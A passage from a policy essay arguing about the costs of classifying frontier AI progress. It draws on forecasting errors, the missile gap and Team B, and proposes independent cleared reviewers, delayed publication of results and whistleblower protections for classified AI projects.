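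He blames two mistakes for many of his inaccurate forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, although a jump from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%. Neither mistake came from a lack of public data. By the end of 2025 he had recognized both errors from the newer results, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

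Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Epoch AI also said forecasters overestimated progress in 2025. Both findings are compatible with Todd's, since he covers a longer period and some of his largest misses concern mathematics in 2026.

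Todd could improve only because new results kept arriving and he could compare them with what he had written. With a year's delay, he would have made the same mistakes for a year longer. The public therefore has something to lose from secrecy even if, as a defender of secrecy could argue, it misread the evidence it had.

### How secrecy can exaggerate progress

Secrecy can also make a programme look more advanced than it is, as it did with the "missile gap" that Garrison Lovely cited against the congressional commission. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans believed it was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American analysts could not inspect the factories, so they estimated what the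 Soviet Union could build.

In June 1961 US intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 operational launchers for intercontinental missiles. That September it lowered the estimate to 10 to 25, after new satellite photographs showed that most of the suspected bases did not exist. The actual number appears to have been only four. The United States went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles.

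An AI laboratory could gain from a similar mistake. It might hint at a secret model to raise money, attract staff or frighten a competitor. Officials running a classified project could do the same to protect their budget, and their rivals abroad could cite the hint to demand a budget of their own. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a commentator quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* expressed this suspicion: "Oh, we have this powerful model, but you can’t evaluate it yourself." The commentator did not doubt all the results but wanted to know the test conditions and how much people had helped. Epoch AI's review later answered part of this because the benchmarks existed outside Anthropic.

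### The companies' own secrecy

Supporters of classification can fairly answer many of these worries by pointing out that the leading laboratories stopped publishing their main methods years ago. Outsiders already have to guess at the efficiency gains in the second illustration. If the government classified a method that a laboratory was never going to publish, outside forecasters would lose nothing. They would also still have most of the tests, prices, chip sales figures and satellite images.

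This is largely right about methods, though companies let more information out than a state secrecy regime would. Meta advertised its tenfold saving because it wanted people to take its new model seriously, and OpenAI disclosed its power capacity though it had no obligation to. Engineers who change jobs take with them a general sense of what works. Each company decides for itself what to reveal, so one company's disclosure often gives clues about the others. A classification rule would bind all of them, and people unsure where the limits lay would probably say less than the rule allowed.

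Companies keep their training methods secret but sell their models, and outsiders learn nearly everything they know about AI capabilities from the models on sale. A government project built for military advantage might not sell its models. Critics of classification therefore have more reason to worry about a rule that keeps models off the market, or that classifies the test scores of restricted models, than about one that covers only training methods.

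### Reviewers with clearances

Officials could let independent experts examine the secret evidence and publish their conclusions. A reviewer with a security clearance might report, with an error range, that the best model had improved twice as fast this year as last, without disclosing the tests and methods. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic worked similarly, and readers who could not see the specific evidence had to trust METR.

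Such trust can be misplaced even if the reviewers are honest. In 1976 the CIA gave a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, access to secret intelligence on Soviet forces. The panel concluded that the agency had been too complacent, and suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had about 235. The organizers had chosen people who already thought the official estimates understated the threat, and few outsiders could examine the panel's reasoning at the time.

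It would be better if the project did not choose its own reviewers. Congress, the courts and scientific academies could each appoint some of them for fixed terms, so that no official could replace a reviewer for giving an unwelcome answer. Reviewers should also have the right to name the tests they want run, because even a very good panel could reach the wrong answer if the project's staff chose which models and results to show it.

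Someone would still have to check the reviewers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has staff with security clearances who could check whether a panel had seen everything it asked for. A second team could study the same evidence without knowing the first team's conclusion, and the government could publish both estimates. If one team thought progress had doubled and the other thought it had barely changed, the public would learn how uncertain the estimates were.

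Delayed publication would also let people without clearances check the reviewers' estimates. Reviewers could record their estimates when they made them, and the government could release them with the underlying test results after, say, a year. Outsiders could then score the panel as Todd scored other forecasters, and stop trusting a panel that was repeatedly wrong. At the pace in the first illustration, year-old results would be too low by a factor of eight. Officials could reduce this error by releasing overall scores within a few months and holding back only the details that would help an attacker or a rival. They would need a fixed deadline, because repeated extensions could delay scoring until after the reviewers had retired.

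### Protection for whistleblowers

Reviews and delayed releases both fail if the project hides a model from the people who are supposed to know about it, and the remaining safeguard is then an employee who tells them. Trade secret law already protects someone who confidentially reports a suspected crime to a government official, but a classified project would also need a channel for reporting information that most officials are not allowed to see.

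The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 offers a model. An employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the agency's head has a week to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. The law counts a false statement to Congress as an urgent concern, but not a difference of opinion about policy.

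That distinction would cause problems in AI. An engineer who knew that officials had hidden a model from Congress would have a clear case, but one who thought they were underrating the pace of progress might have only an opinion, even if it was correct and important. The law is also written for intelligence agencies, so an engineer at a private laboratory might have no protection unless the work fell under one of their contracts. A new law could let anyone on a classified AI project report that its leaders had materially misled reviewers or Congress about what the models could do.

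Employees would also need protection before they reported anything. A project could sideline likely whistleblowers, as the company does in *AI 2027*, or withdraw a troublesome engineer's clearance on vague security grounds, leaving the engineer unable to do the job or see the evidence. An outside body would need the power to review such decisions quickly and restore clearances, because at a four-month doubling time, a year-long appeal would concern models the project had long since replaced.
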